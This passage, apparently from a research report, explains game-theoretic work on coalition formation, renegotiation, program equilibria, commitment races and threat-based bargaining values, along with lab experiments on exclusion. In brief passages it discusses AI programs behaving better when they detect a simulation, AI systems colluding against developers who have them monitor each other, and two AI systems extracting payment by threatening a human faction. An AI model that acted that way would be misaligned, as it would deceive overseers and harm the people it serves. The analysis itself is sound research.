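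As Ray and Vohra explain, the proof relies on Hyndman and Ray's assumption that a player who gets the same either way prefers the others to do better. Suppose A and B can produce 1 together, C and D can produce 1, all four can produce 3, and no other group produces anything. Without the assumption, the two pairs may form and stay separate, producing only 2 in total, because whoever rejects a proposal for all four expects to claim the whole extra 1 next. With it, a player will propose the larger agreement even if it expects a refusal, because its existing agreement protects it and anyone who refuses must expect something better still.

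Only the final outcome is efficient. Players may spend time in smaller coalitions before reaching it, and they don't recover what they lose during that time.

### Stuck with a bad partner

Renegotiation can also solve the clean-air game. If A has stayed out, B and C can end their agreement so that all three then sign a new one that gives each of them 12, much as in Diamantoudi and Xue's model. A can't then go back to being the outsider without the others' consent.

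If A can commit to staying out for a long time, B and C may prefer to pay it to join. Full cooperation would raise the total from 30 to 36. If the three split the extra 6 equally, A gets 18 and B and C get 9 each. A gets the best terms despite joining last because it already has 16 as an outsider, unlike H, which had nothing and got the worst terms.

An example that Ray and Vohra call the failed partnership shows how renegotiation can break down. The three players cannot usefully form a single partnership, and A is a bad partner for anyone:

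| Who acts together | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| A and C | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B and C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose A and B became partners when they expected better results, and A, B and C all know they would now do better apart. B needs A's consent to leave, but A knows that B and C would then team up and leave it with nothing. If A consented, it would get 6 for one period and nothing afterwards, instead of 5 in every period. It would therefore agree only if its discount factor were below one sixth, and otherwise the bad partnership lasts.

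B and C could reassure A by promising not to become partners. Employers use no-compete clauses in a similar way, to release an executive without losing that person to a rival. With such a promise, all three could separate and get 6 each. Ray and Vohra wonder whether A, having given up its only contract, could hold B and C to a promise about contracts between themselves. For AI systems, a promise never to sign a deal with someone anywhere would also be among the hardest to verify. The promise would rule out the partnership with the largest total, too.

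B and C could instead buy A out. They would gain 15 between them by becoming partners, while A would lose 5. If they must pay in advance, the sum may be large, since an income of 5 per period is worth 50 today at a discount factor of 0.9. A verifiable commitment to pay in instalments would make the buyout much easier.

The failed partnership would not arise if the players started out separately, because B and C would team up. Hyndman and Ray show that in three-player games with externalities, there is generally some starting point from which the players can reach an efficient outcome. They also find a four-player game in which players whose strategies ignore the past never settle on an efficient outcome, wherever they start.

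### Creating a problem and charging to end it

The payment that makes the failed partnership possible can do harm in other situations. Armando Gomes and Philippe Jehiel showed this in 2005 with an example that Ray and Vohra retell. Suppose three players get 6 each when they act separately, while any two who become partners get 5 each and leave the third with nothing. Any partnership makes all three players worse off, so without side payments nobody would form one.

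With side payments, A and B can become partners to make C pay them to split up. The partnership lowers A's and B's payoffs by 1 each per period and C's by 6, so C is willing to pay. Once all three are separate again, the next player to propose can form another harmful partnership and demand another payment. Gomes and Jehiel found that when each player is equally likely to propose, the three never settle on acting separately in any equilibrium where strategies ignore the past.

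If binding agreements were easy to make, such a ransom would be easier to collect, because C could be sure that paying would end the partnership. To stop the demands, C would also need to buy a promise that nobody will form such a partnership again. The simplest way to do this is a contract in which all three agree to act separately and which no pair can change without the third.

Ray and Vohra give two sets of conditions under which players who ignore the past eventually reach an efficient outcome, even with externalities:

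- The players can't make side payments in advance, but an agreement among all of them can give everyone at least as much as any other arrangement.
- They can make such payments, and there is some efficient outcome that no group can leave in a way that harms a player who did not consent.

A contract can meet either condition if it covers everyone and can be changed only by unanimous agreement. But real no-compete clauses usually expire, and the parties then face the same temptations as before.

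### Agreements that expire

Agreements that lapse on a set date give nobody a permanent veto. Ray and Vohra apply them to the clean-air game by letting each agreement last one period. If A leaves the three-way agreement, it gets 16 while B and C stay together. Then B or C also leaves and everyone gets 6, after which all three sign again and get 12 each.

A therefore compares 16 now and 6 next period with 12 in both. It stays if

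12 + 12δ > 16 + 6δ,

which holds when the discount factor is above two thirds. Patient players will thus cooperate indefinitely, although no agreement binds them for longer than one period.

If an outsider gets 19 instead of 16, the comparison becomes 12 + 12δ against 19 + 6δ, and leaving is better at every discount factor below 1. The players then repeat a cycle in which all three cooperate, one leaves, the other two separate, and all three sign again. The average payoffs in the three stages are 12, 11 and 6, so over time each player gets about 9.67 per period instead of 12.

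By the same calculation, full cooperation cannot last if an outsider gets 18 or more, however patient the players are. Diamantoudi and Xue's farsighted test would still count full cooperation as stable if an outsider gets 19, because the test depends only on where a chain of moves ends, not on what players earn on the way. Ray and Vohra note that a different fixed term would not change their analysis. A rule that nobody can leave without the others' consent would prevent the circle.

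### Agreements built on other agreements

*Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) examines whether larger groups end up in full cooperation or in such a circle. In its model, an existing coalition can sign a further agreement as a single party. Heitzig's running example is trade in emissions permits, where two countries link their markets and the resulting bloc may later link with a third.

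In Heitzig's model, a new agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers, and the signatories divide what they gain over their payoffs without it. Ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement built on it. Heitzig studies two rules for ending one. Under the first, everyone in the largest agreement that would end must consent. Under the second, any single member of the agreement being ended can decide to end it. Full cooperation always gives the largest total payoff, and payments are unlimited.

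Because each gain depends on the agreements already in force, the order of signing affects the shares. If A, B and H sign together and split the gain equally, they get 4 each. If A and B sign first, H gets 0.67, as in the calculation above. Joining last can also be an advantage. In one of Heitzig's examples, three identical countries get 4.5 each if they link at once. If two link first, the third gets 5.5 when it joins and the other two get 4 each.

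Heitzig proves that full cooperation, once reached, lasts forever for any discount factor and under either rule for ending agreements. If everyone must consent, it lasts because the players' total payoff is already at its maximum, so no change can benefit them all.

The argument for the other rule is more surprising. Suppose A and B have an agreement and then sign a larger one with H. A can end the larger agreement, which brings back the pair, or end its agreement with B, which leaves all three alone. But A could have had the first result by refusing to sign, and the second by leaving B beforehand, so it would not have signed if it had preferred either.

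This result doesn't contradict the circle in the clean-air game, where one player left and the other two stayed together, because Heitzig leaves out that kind of withdrawal. In the model, the agreement ends for everyone when one member leaves, so nobody can leave and still benefit from the others' cooperation. A treaty might need a clause that does the same before the result could apply to it.

### Getting everyone to sign

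Heitzig also shows that, apart from exact ties, players can settle permanently only on full cooperation. If they don't reach it, they must keep forming and ending smaller agreements forever. Heitzig can exclude this in several cases:

- The players are impatient enough, and every agreement immediately benefits its signatories. Nobody then gives up a present gain for better terms later, so coalitions only grow.
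- There are three players. The only way back from a pair to no agreement is for a member of the pair to end it, and the same player can't gain both by forming the pair and by dissolving it.
- Every player gets more in its worst version of full cooperation than in its best partial arrangement, and ending an agreement requires everyone's consent.

With four or more players, disagreement over shares could in principle prevent full cooperation. An agreement among all the players divides the total according to which agreements existed just before it, and everyone must sign it. A player in a weak position at that time may refuse and wait for a better moment. When its position improves, another player's may have worsened, and that player may refuse instead.

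Heitzig built a four-player example in which two pairs formed and dissolved in rotation forever. This was an equilibrium under an earlier definition of when a move is worth making, but it isn't under the present one. Heitzig now proves that no such cycle can follow a fixed schedule, because at some point a player would rather stay where it is. Nobody has found a cycle that moves at random or ruled one out. Computer searches of two four-player models, one of a public good and one of competing firms, found only equilibria that end in full cooperation. This is encouraging, although the searches covered a small part of what is possible.

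### Why faster bargaining may not help

When the group goes one period without full cooperation, its long-run average payoff per period falls by 1 − δ times the value it forgoes, where δ is the discount factor. Leaving out H forgoes 2, so one period's delay lowers the average by 0.2 at a discount factor of 0.9 and by only 0.002 at 0.999. Patient players therefore lose very little by holding out for better shares, which is why Heitzig finds full cooperation hardest to guarantee when the discount factor is close to 1, as it would be for fast software agents.

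Faster bargaining makes a delay of a few rounds nearly harmless, provided everyone eventually signs. If they never sign, faster bargaining doesn't reduce the loss, because the players forgo the same value every year.

Heitzig finds that the outlook improves if signatories divide the long-term gain from an agreement instead of the immediate one, setting their payments to account for the later agreements it makes more or less likely. With payments set this way, if full cooperation lasts once it forms, agreeing to it raises every player's long-term payoff by a fixed share of the group's gain. But very patient players in a cycle get almost the same long-term payoff wherever they are in it, because they will pass through all of it many times. They therefore gain less by waiting for a better moment to sign than by signing now.

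This argument shows that patient players will reach full cooperation if ending an agreement takes everyone's consent and the necessary payments don't grow too fast as players become more patient. Heitzig's second result replaces both conditions with the assumption that no agreement ever makes its signatories jointly worse off in the long term. Nobody then gains by ending an agreement, and n players reach full cooperation after at most n − 1 agreements. It is hard to know in advance whether real agreements would meet this assumption, because their long-term value depends on everything that follows.

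Heitzig considers the choice between dividing immediate and long-term gains the most important one for designers of negotiating software. The rule for ending agreements also matters. Any software agent can stop carrying out an agreement unless something outside the negotiation prevents it, such as a court or a contract backed by collateral. Verifiable commitments could do the same. Requiring everyone's consent to end an agreement would bring AI agents closer to the cases in which Heitzig can prove that full cooperation forms.

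Dividing long-term gains would still be difficult. Heitzig assumes that all players share a correct forecast of how the negotiations will unfold, and regards this as especially doubtful for agents that different people designed independently. Unlimited payments are another strong assumption. If a player would lose heavily from full cooperation and the others can't pay enough to compensate it, the group may settle for a partial agreement.

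When four or more patient players divide immediate gains and any of them can end an agreement, Heitzig can neither prove that all of them will eventually sign nor construct an example in which they don't. This is the case that fast software agents would most plausibly face without outside enforcement.

### Promises to those who are not at the table

Coalition members may also want something from outsiders without letting them join. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) studies a fixed coalition that repeatedly renegotiates how everyone should behave, including players who take no part in the talks. No court enforces the result, so players keep a promise only if breaking it would harm them later.

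They find that insiders cannot motivate an outsider with rewards or punishments that would come after the next renegotiation. When the insiders meet again, they choose whatever suits them best from then on, regardless of what they promised the outsider. If they renegotiate in every period, they must pay the outsider in the same period that it does what they want. The payment is credible because the insiders can punish one another later for failing to make it.

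Miller and Watson work through a case with three identical nations, two of them insiders. Each nation's payoff is the total effort of all three to cut emissions, minus the square of its own effort. Left to itself, each would choose an effort of 0.5. Two patient insiders raise theirs to 1, the best level for the pair, and pay the outsider 1 to raise its effort to 1.5. The payoffs follow from their formulas:

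| Arrangement | Each member of the pair gets | The third nation gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| The pair cooperates but pays nothing | 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| The pair cooperates and pays the outsider | 2 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| All three cooperate | 2.25 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

Paying the outsider recovers two thirds of what the three lose by not all cooperating, and the insiders get all of that gain. The payment just covers the outsider's net cost of the extra effort, so the outsider ends up no better off than if it had refused. An outsider can therefore contribute more than anyone else without having any say.

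Miller and Watson also conclude that an insider ends up better off than an otherwise identical outsider. Their example supports this only when players are fairly impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.57. Above that, the outsider does better, as in the table, which applies to discount factors of 0.75 and above. They leave open whether the insiders would eventually invite the outsider to join.

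Verifiable commitments would let insiders make longer-lasting promises to an outsider, but only if the insiders can't revise those promises on their own. If A and B promise H a yearly payment in a contract they can amend without H, H can count on the money only until they next renegotiate. To rely on it for longer, H would need either a veto over amendments or the money held in escrow on terms that A and B can't change.

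## Theory: commitments that depend on other commitments, and threats

In most of the models so far, one party proposes an agreement and the others sign it or refuse. Parties can also bind themselves separately through conditional commitments, where each party's promise depends on what the others have promised, such as "We will publish our safety tests if you publish yours." These promises are easy to write in software, and the other side can rely on them if it can check which code is running. They can lead to cooperation without a joint contract, but parties can use them just as easily to make threats.

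### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1.

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz 2004), each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program has exactly the same text and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is called a program equilibrium. The programs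 cooperate even though the players meet only once and no court enforces cooperation.

Conditional promises need careful wording because they can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment respond to the other commitment itself, such as the text of the advertisement, rather than to the resulting action. In one of its examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by hiring a tougher one.

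### Many stable outcomes

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game, conditional commitments can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its floor. A player's floor is the most it could get if the other player tried to hold its payoff down. Economists call results like this folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that many of them knew before anyone published it.

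In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's floor is 1. Mutual cooperation, mutual defection and many unequal outcomes all meet it. For example, A can submit a program that defects a third of the time if B's program always cooperates with it, and that always defects otherwise. B's program cooperates with this exact program and defects against any other. A then gets 3.33 on average and B gets 2. B would prefer an equal deal, but if it changes its program, A's program always defects and B gets at most 1.

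Verifiable commitments therefore make fair cooperation possible, but no more likely than an unequal deal. The outcome has to be selected by something else, such as custom, bargaining or the order in which the players commit. A preliminary paper, *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), proves that a suitably designed commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency, though the players would still have to agree on who designs it.

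### Programs that tolerate differences

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though a comment doesn't change what a program does. AI systems from different developers would differ by much more than a comment.

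*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) relies on proof instead of matching text. Its program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which states that if a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, so it is true. The system can prove this much from the code, so it can also prove that both cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have checked a version of this theory in Lean for programs that can search only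 for proofs of limited length.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) acknowledges that proofs of this kind may be impossible to find for a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that only needs to run its opponent. With a small probability, say one in ten, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If two of these programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates straight away, and all the earlier ones copy it. A player who always defects against this program gets 4 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.3 on average, much less than the 3 from cooperating. The method fails if the other program can tell that it is in a simulation and behaves better there, which is a real concern with language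 models.

### Adding a third program

Tennenholtz's result extends to any number of players. In the clean-air game, suppose each of the three players submits a program that contributes only if all three programs have the same text. Everyone then contributes and gets 12. If A instead submits a program that doesn't contribute, B and C don't contribute either, and A gets 6 rather than the 16 it would get if B and C still contributed.

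B and C would do better by continuing as a pair, which would give them 7 each, but their programs already rule this out. This weakens Ray's objection that outsiders have no reason to do as much harm as they can, because players can commit to a harsh response in advance and lose nothing as long as nobody triggers it.

The same game has other program equilibria. In one, A's program never contributes, while B's and C's each contribute as long as the other does. A then gets 16, B and C get 7 each, and none of them gains by switching programs alone. In another, nobody contributes.

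Tennenholtz's programs deter a single player from changing its program, but two players may change theirs together. In the majority game, suppose all three programs vote for an equal split if their texts match, and if one player's text differs, the other two programs shut that player out. A can't gain by changing its program alone. But A and B can both submit new programs that give them half the prize each, and C's program can't stop them. Whatever the division of the prize, some pair can gain by changing programs together, because the game's core is empty.

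An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group can do better by changing its members' strategies together. Full cooperation in the clean-air game is a strong equilibrium because B and C would get at most 7 each if they broke away together. Conditional programs can therefore protect an agreement among all players if any group that splits off would be worse off, but not if two players can take the whole prize.

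Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study whether a mediator can make more outcomes stable against deviations by groups of players, an idea they developed further in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). The mediator follows a rule that everyone knows and acts only for players who choose to let it. They prove that such a mediator can stabilize desirable outcomes in many games where the players could not do so alone. In the clean-air game, it could contribute on behalf of all three players if all three signed up, and otherwise for nobody. The mediator doesn't help in the majority game, because any two players can still take the prize without it.

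Even a lone deviator can be harder to deter when there are three players. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, B and C can each either give 3 to every player or take 8 for themselves. A can fine one of them 3 and pass the money to the other. If B and C both give, everyone gets 6. If only B takes the 8, it gets 11, and A's fine reduces this to 8, which is still more than 6. The fine deters B only if C also stops giving, which lowers B's payoff to 5.

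A and C must therefore both respond to B, and each needs to know who cheated first. If A's program simulates only B and sees it take, A can't tell whether B is cheating or punishing C. If it simulates both B and C, each simulation may start two more, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. Simulating programs can then support every outcome that gives each player more than its floor. Without shared random numbers, they can't support all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

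Cooperation between programs may also harm people outside the game. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in cases where developers have AI systems check on one another, so they treat mutual cooperation between the systems as collusion. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, programs could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other. Transparency that helps AI systems keep their promises to each other could therefore harm people who rely on those systems to report each other.

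### Agreements that everyone must confirm

Players might avoid bad outcomes by negotiating before they bind themselves. In *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025), each player repeatedly proposes an action for itself. When every player repeats its previous proposal, the proposed actions become binding. Delay does not reduce payoffs, and players may propose only actions that they could end up agreeing to.

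The result can still be inefficient, even if payments are possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players may settle on defection. If each expects the other to keep proposing defection, neither gains by proposing to cooperate.

Gavan's restriction rules out some of the threats behind the folk theorem. Suppose two firms sell at a price of 10 minus their total output. One firm's cost per unit is 3 and the other's is 1. The high-cost firm could reduce its rival's profit to zero by committing to flood the market, though carrying out the threat would lose it money. In Gavan's model, it can't make this threat because it would never agree to sell at a loss, so its rival earns a profit of at least 4. If the firms could make verifiable commitments outside the negotiation, such self-damaging threats would become believable again.

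Gavan also lets groups change their negotiating plans together. This can restore efficiency, but it can also leave no stable agreement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The two players would always replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation, so they could never agree to defect. This means they can't propose defection as a punishment, so nothing stops one of them from insisting on defecting while the other cooperates.

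### The race to commit first

The order of commitments can decide who benefits. In the clean-air game, A gets 16 if it is the first to prove that it will never contribute. If B and C have already proved that they will contribute only if all three do, A gets 6 by staying out and 12 by joining, so it joins. Each side therefore wants to commit before the other. If all three rush to commit to staying out, they get 6 each.

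Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, named this the commitment races problem in 2019. The parties have a reason to bind themselves before they have thought carefully or learned what the others want. Better verification may intensify the race, because an early commitment brings an advantage only if others can see and believe it. Leskelä notes that credible commitments can make agreements more stable, but can also make threats more effective.

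Commitments that sometimes fail can also cause conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) describes a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford in which two bargainers can each try to commit to a large share. If each attempt is unlikely enough to succeed, both bargainers try, each hoping that only its own commitment will hold. Sometimes both commitments hold, and no deal is possible.

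Binding offers of payment don't reliably solve such problems. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that players who can promise each other payments for particular actions may still end up with an inefficient outcome, even with complete information and free contracting. Each player chooses its offers to increase its own payoff, which may not maximize the total payoff.

### Revealing information on conditions

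According to *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), when parties have private information, conditional commitments can support only outcomes that give no party a reason to misrepresent what it knows. This may exclude every efficient outcome. For example, a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation may fail to trade even when both would gain, because the buyer has a reason to understate its valuation and the seller has a reason to overstate its own.

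Parties might avoid this by proving their private information, but doing so can put them at risk. Suppose an AI developer can prove how capable its system is only by letting a rival inspect it, and the inspection would also reveal a security flaw. The developer might prefer not to allow it. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), players can make disclosure depend on the other side's commitments. The developer could then allow the inspection only if the rival had already committed to fair terms and to not exploiting the flaw.

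DiGiovanni and Clifton give examples in which efficient outcomes are possible with conditional disclosure but not with unconditional disclosure. Conditional disclosure works only for facts that a party can prove. Their result is another folk theorem, so it shows that more outcomes are possible but not which one will occur.

### When everyone has to agree

Miettinen and Vanberg study how the voting rule affects hard-line commitments. In their model, players divide a prize of 1. At the start of each round, every player can announce the least it will accept in that round. Each announcement binds with probability ρ. Otherwise, the player has found a loophole and can accept less. Everyone sees which announcements bind before a randomly chosen player proposes a division.

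With three players and majority rule, nobody gains by insisting on a large share, because the proposer would choose the partner who demands less. The players agree at once, and one of them gets nothing.

If all three must agree, nobody can be left out for demanding too much. There is then always an equilibrium in which each player demands so much that a deal is possible only if at most one demand binds. The probability of this in any round is

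(1 − ρ)²(1 + 2ρ).

A player gains nothing by demanding less, because to make a deal possible when one other demand also binds, it would have to demand no more than it expects to get by waiting. The figures below follow from Miettinen and Vanberg's formulas at a discount factor of 0.9.

| Chance that a demand binds | Each player demands | Chance of a deal per round | Share of the prize's value that survives the delay |
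|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 50% | 91% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 10% | 54% |
| 95% | 0.96 | 0.7% | 7% |

More reliable commitments make this deadlock much worse, but they also make a better equilibrium possible, in which everyone demands exactly a third and the players agree at once. Suppose one player considers demanding slightly more, just enough that a deal now needs one of the others to have a loophole. If its demand binds, it gains when it isn't the proposer and at least one of the others has a loophole, which has probability ⅔(1 − ρ²). It loses an equal amount when both of the others' demands bind, which has probability ρ². Demanding a third is therefore best if

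ρ² ≥ ⅔(1 − ρ²), which gives ρ ≥ √(2/5), or about 0.63.

Highly reliable commitments can lead either to an immediate equal split or to a very long deadlock, depending on what the players expect one another to do. The reliability needed for the immediate equal split to be an equilibrium rises quickly with the number of players.

Faster bargaining limits the damage. If demands bind 80 percent of the time, the deadlock reduces the prize's value by 46 percent at a discount factor of 0.9 but by less than 1 percent at 0.999. An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), likewise concludes that unanimity does the most harm in large groups with long gaps between meetings. In the model, however, every commitment lapses at the end of the round. Software agents that bound themselves permanently to incompatible demands would have no later chance to find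 a loophole.

Miettinen and Vanberg find that requiring the consent of all players but one removes the deadlock. That rule leaves out at most one player, who is 1% of a group of 100 but a third of a group of three. Leaving out a player who would have added something may also waste value, which can't happen in their model because the prize is fixed.

The veto that protects a weak party therefore also lets it gain by making extreme demands. A group could try to prevent this by guaranteeing every member a minimum share and requiring only all but one of them to agree on how to divide the rest. But the members would first have to agree on the minimum, and a party that could block that agreement might make its extreme demands at that stage instead.

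### What a threat is worth

If players can bind themselves to threats, the shares they agree on may depend on how much each could hurt the other. In 2013, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed a way to calculate these shares for two players. Their cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, assumes the players can pay each other and will choose the actions with the largest total payoff.

Suppose A and B can earn 10 together. If talks fail and each carries out its best threat, A gets 1 and B gets −5. To find these threats, treat the conflict as a contest in which A tries to make the gap between their payoffs as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible. The gap here is 6, and A's threat advantage is half of it, or 3. Each player gets half of the joint total, adjusted by the threat advantage:

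A gets 10/2 + 3 = 8, and B gets 10/2 − 3 = 2.

A never has to carry out its threat, which would reduce its own payoff from 8 to 1, but B has to believe that it would. If A could walk away with 2, it would prefer that to a fight that leaves it with 1, so B might ignore the threat. A verifiable commitment to fight would remove this doubt and so be worth a lot to A. The calculation also assumes that both players can commit to threats. If only one can, that player may get more than its coco value.

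### Threats among several parties

With more than two players, each group can threaten everyone outside it. Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman published a value for such games in 2021. They define a group's threat power as its members' total payoff minus the total payoff of everyone else, when each side tries to shift that difference in its own favor. The threat power of all the players together is the largest total they can earn.

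A player's value is the average of one number for each group size, from the player alone to the full group. The number for each size is the average threat power of all groups of that size that include the player. In the two-player example, A has a threat power of 6 alone and the two players together have 10, so A's value is (6 + 10)/2 = 8, the same as before.

Now return to the two AI systems, A and B, who earn 10 together, and the human faction, H, who raises the total to 12. All other groups earn nothing. Without any power to harm each other, H alone has a threat power of 0 − 10 = −10, H with either A or B has 0, and all three have 12. H's value is therefore

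(−10 + 0 + 12)/3 = 0.67.

This equals H's Shapley value. The shares change if some of the parties can do harm:

| What the parties can do | A and B each get | H gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can harm anyone | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| A and B together can cost H 6, at no cost to themselves | 6.67 | −1.33 |
| They can do this, but H can also cut their joint earnings by 6 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| Nobody can harm H, but H can block the joint work of A and B | 4 | 4 |

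In the second row, H belongs to the full coalition and adds 2 to the coalition's earnings, but ends up with a negative payoff because it has to pay A and B not to harm it. An agreement can therefore include everyone and waste nothing, yet leave one party worse off than if it had never met the others. If A and B gave up their threat, H would gain 2 but they would each lose 1, so they have no reason to give it up without compensation. H could protect itself with an equally strong threat of its own, as in the third row.

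Kohlberg and Neyman's value assumes that the players reach the largest total payoff, so it assigns a value to each party's position without showing that they will agree. It also counts the threats of every possible group. But if A and B can verify each other's promises and neither can verify H's, a joint threat by A and H against B may not be believable, while one by A and B against H is.

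## Experiments with people

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter can pay participants exactly what they agreed on, so nobody gains by breaking a deal, and can tell everyone what each coalition is worth. These conditions are rare outside game theory, and they let economists observe which coalitions people form without having to enforce their deals themselves.

### Leaving out the third person

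Okada and Riedl (2005) ran one of the most direct tests in *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game*. In each group of three, one person proposed a coalition with one or both of the others and how to split its value. If anyone invited refused, all three got nothing. A pair was always worth less than all three together, by 6.7 to 30 percent depending on the version of the game, and the person left out got nothing.

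If everyone cared only about money, the other two would accept almost any offer. The proposer would invite both and keep nearly everything, and no money would be wasted. But people often refuse offers they consider unfair. If the third person adds 6.7 percent of the total and would refuse anything less than 20 percent, the proposer does better without them.

A large majority of proposers chose a pair when pairs were worth a relatively large amount. In the 1999 version of the paper, Okada and Riedl reported that proposers' choices wasted 5 to 20 percent of the total and left out between a sixth and almost a third of the participants. Proposers could leave out at most one person in each group of three, so between half and nearly all of the groups excluded someone. Okada and Riedl attribute this to selfish proposers correctly expecting responders to punish unfair offers. The responders' insistence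 on fairness thus gave proposers a reason to exclude people. In *When Culture does not matter* (1999), the same economists found no significant difference between participants in Austria and Japan.

These groups had only one chance to agree. In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) let bargaining continue after a refusal, with one of the other two people chosen at random to propose next. Their 108 participants played 20 rounds in groups of three that changed each round. All three could share 300 points, or any two could share 260. A pair was worth 130 points per head and the full group 100, so the worth-per-head condition predicts that patient players will leave someone out.

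In a second version, everyone, including the person left out, got an extra 100 points whatever happened. The extra points didn't change what anyone gained by excluding someone.

| | Outsider gets 0 | Outsider gets 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals that invited only one person | 73% | 88% |
| Refusals when the first proposal was for a pair | 22% | 17% |
| Refusals when the first proposal was for all three | 38% | 65% |
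| Groups that ended with a pair | 78% | 95% |

Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about leaving someone out when that person still got something. If so, guaranteeing outsiders a minimum income could make exclusion more common, although it would also make exclusion less harmful.

Participants formed more pairs as they gained experience, so confusion doesn't explain the results. When outsiders got nothing, pairs rose from 60 percent of agreements in the first five rounds to 94 percent in the last five.

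### How much the proposer keeps

The theory does less well at predicting how a pair divides its points. In the game just described, let x be the least that a patient person will accept. Someone who refuses has an even chance of proposing next and keeping 260 − x. Otherwise, the other person proposes and is equally likely to pick either possible partner, so the person who refused gets x a quarter of the time. This gives

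x = (260 − x)/2 + x/4, so x = 104.

The proposer should therefore keep 156 and offer 104. Instead, pairs moved toward equal shares of 130. In the last round, more than 80 percent of pairs split equally when outsiders got nothing, and all of them did when outsiders got 100. This matches the equal splits in the farsighted models, but people may simply have chosen the most obvious fair division.

Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, combined the data from all experiments up to 2018 that used Baron and Ferejohn's model of majority voting. The most common coalition was the smallest that could win. Most groups agreed without delay, and proposers asked for more than they offered others. But when participants can't communicate, proposers usually keep less than the model predicts.

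Experience and communication brought the results closer to the prediction. Communication may help the proposer in these games because people who fear being left out can offer to accept less.

Baranski and Morton also found that people retaliated against proposers whose offers had failed and against those who had supported the offers. Most bargaining models ignore such reactions. A proposer who expects retaliation has a reason to ask for less, which may partly explain why real proposers' demands are so modest.

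### When groups include everyone

Groups include everyone more often when smaller coalitions are less attractive. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, had 360 students in Tokyo bargain in groups of three over ten different games. Anyone could propose any coalition and division at any time within five minutes, and nobody could withdraw an acceptance. The full group was always worth 120, while pairs were worth between 30 and 120. Only 367 of the 1,200 rounds (31 percent) ended with everyone included.

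The core was empty in five of the games. In some sessions, participants could send chat messages that the whole group saw, and in some they played all ten games with the same two people. The table gives the chance that a group included everyone, calculated from Shinoda and Funaki's regression estimates for participants who played the games in numerical order.

| Conditions | Empty core | Non-empty core |
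|---|---|---|
| New partners each round, no chat | 7% | 35% |
| Same partners, no chat | 9% | 40% |
| New partners each round, chat | 15% | 52% |
| Same partners, chat | 32% | 74% |

A non-empty core made full cooperation much more likely but didn't ensure it. In four of the five games with a non-empty core, the strongest pair was worth 45 or 50 per head, compared with 40 for the full group. In the fifth, the strongest pair was worth only 35 per head, and almost every group included everyone. This fits the worth-per-head condition, but the fifth game also had the largest core and was the only one in which an equal split of the 120 was in the core, so other explanations are possible.

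Chat helped even though the messages weren't binding. But every offer and message was public, so two people couldn't secretly agree to leave out the third. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether private messages would also help.

When people did include everyone, they often ignored differences in bargaining strength. One person was always in the strongest position and another in the weakest, but 148 of the 367 agreements gave all three equal shares. Another 115 gave the two stronger people equal shares and the weakest less. Only 73 gave the strongest person the most and the weakest the least.

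### Rules meant to include everyone

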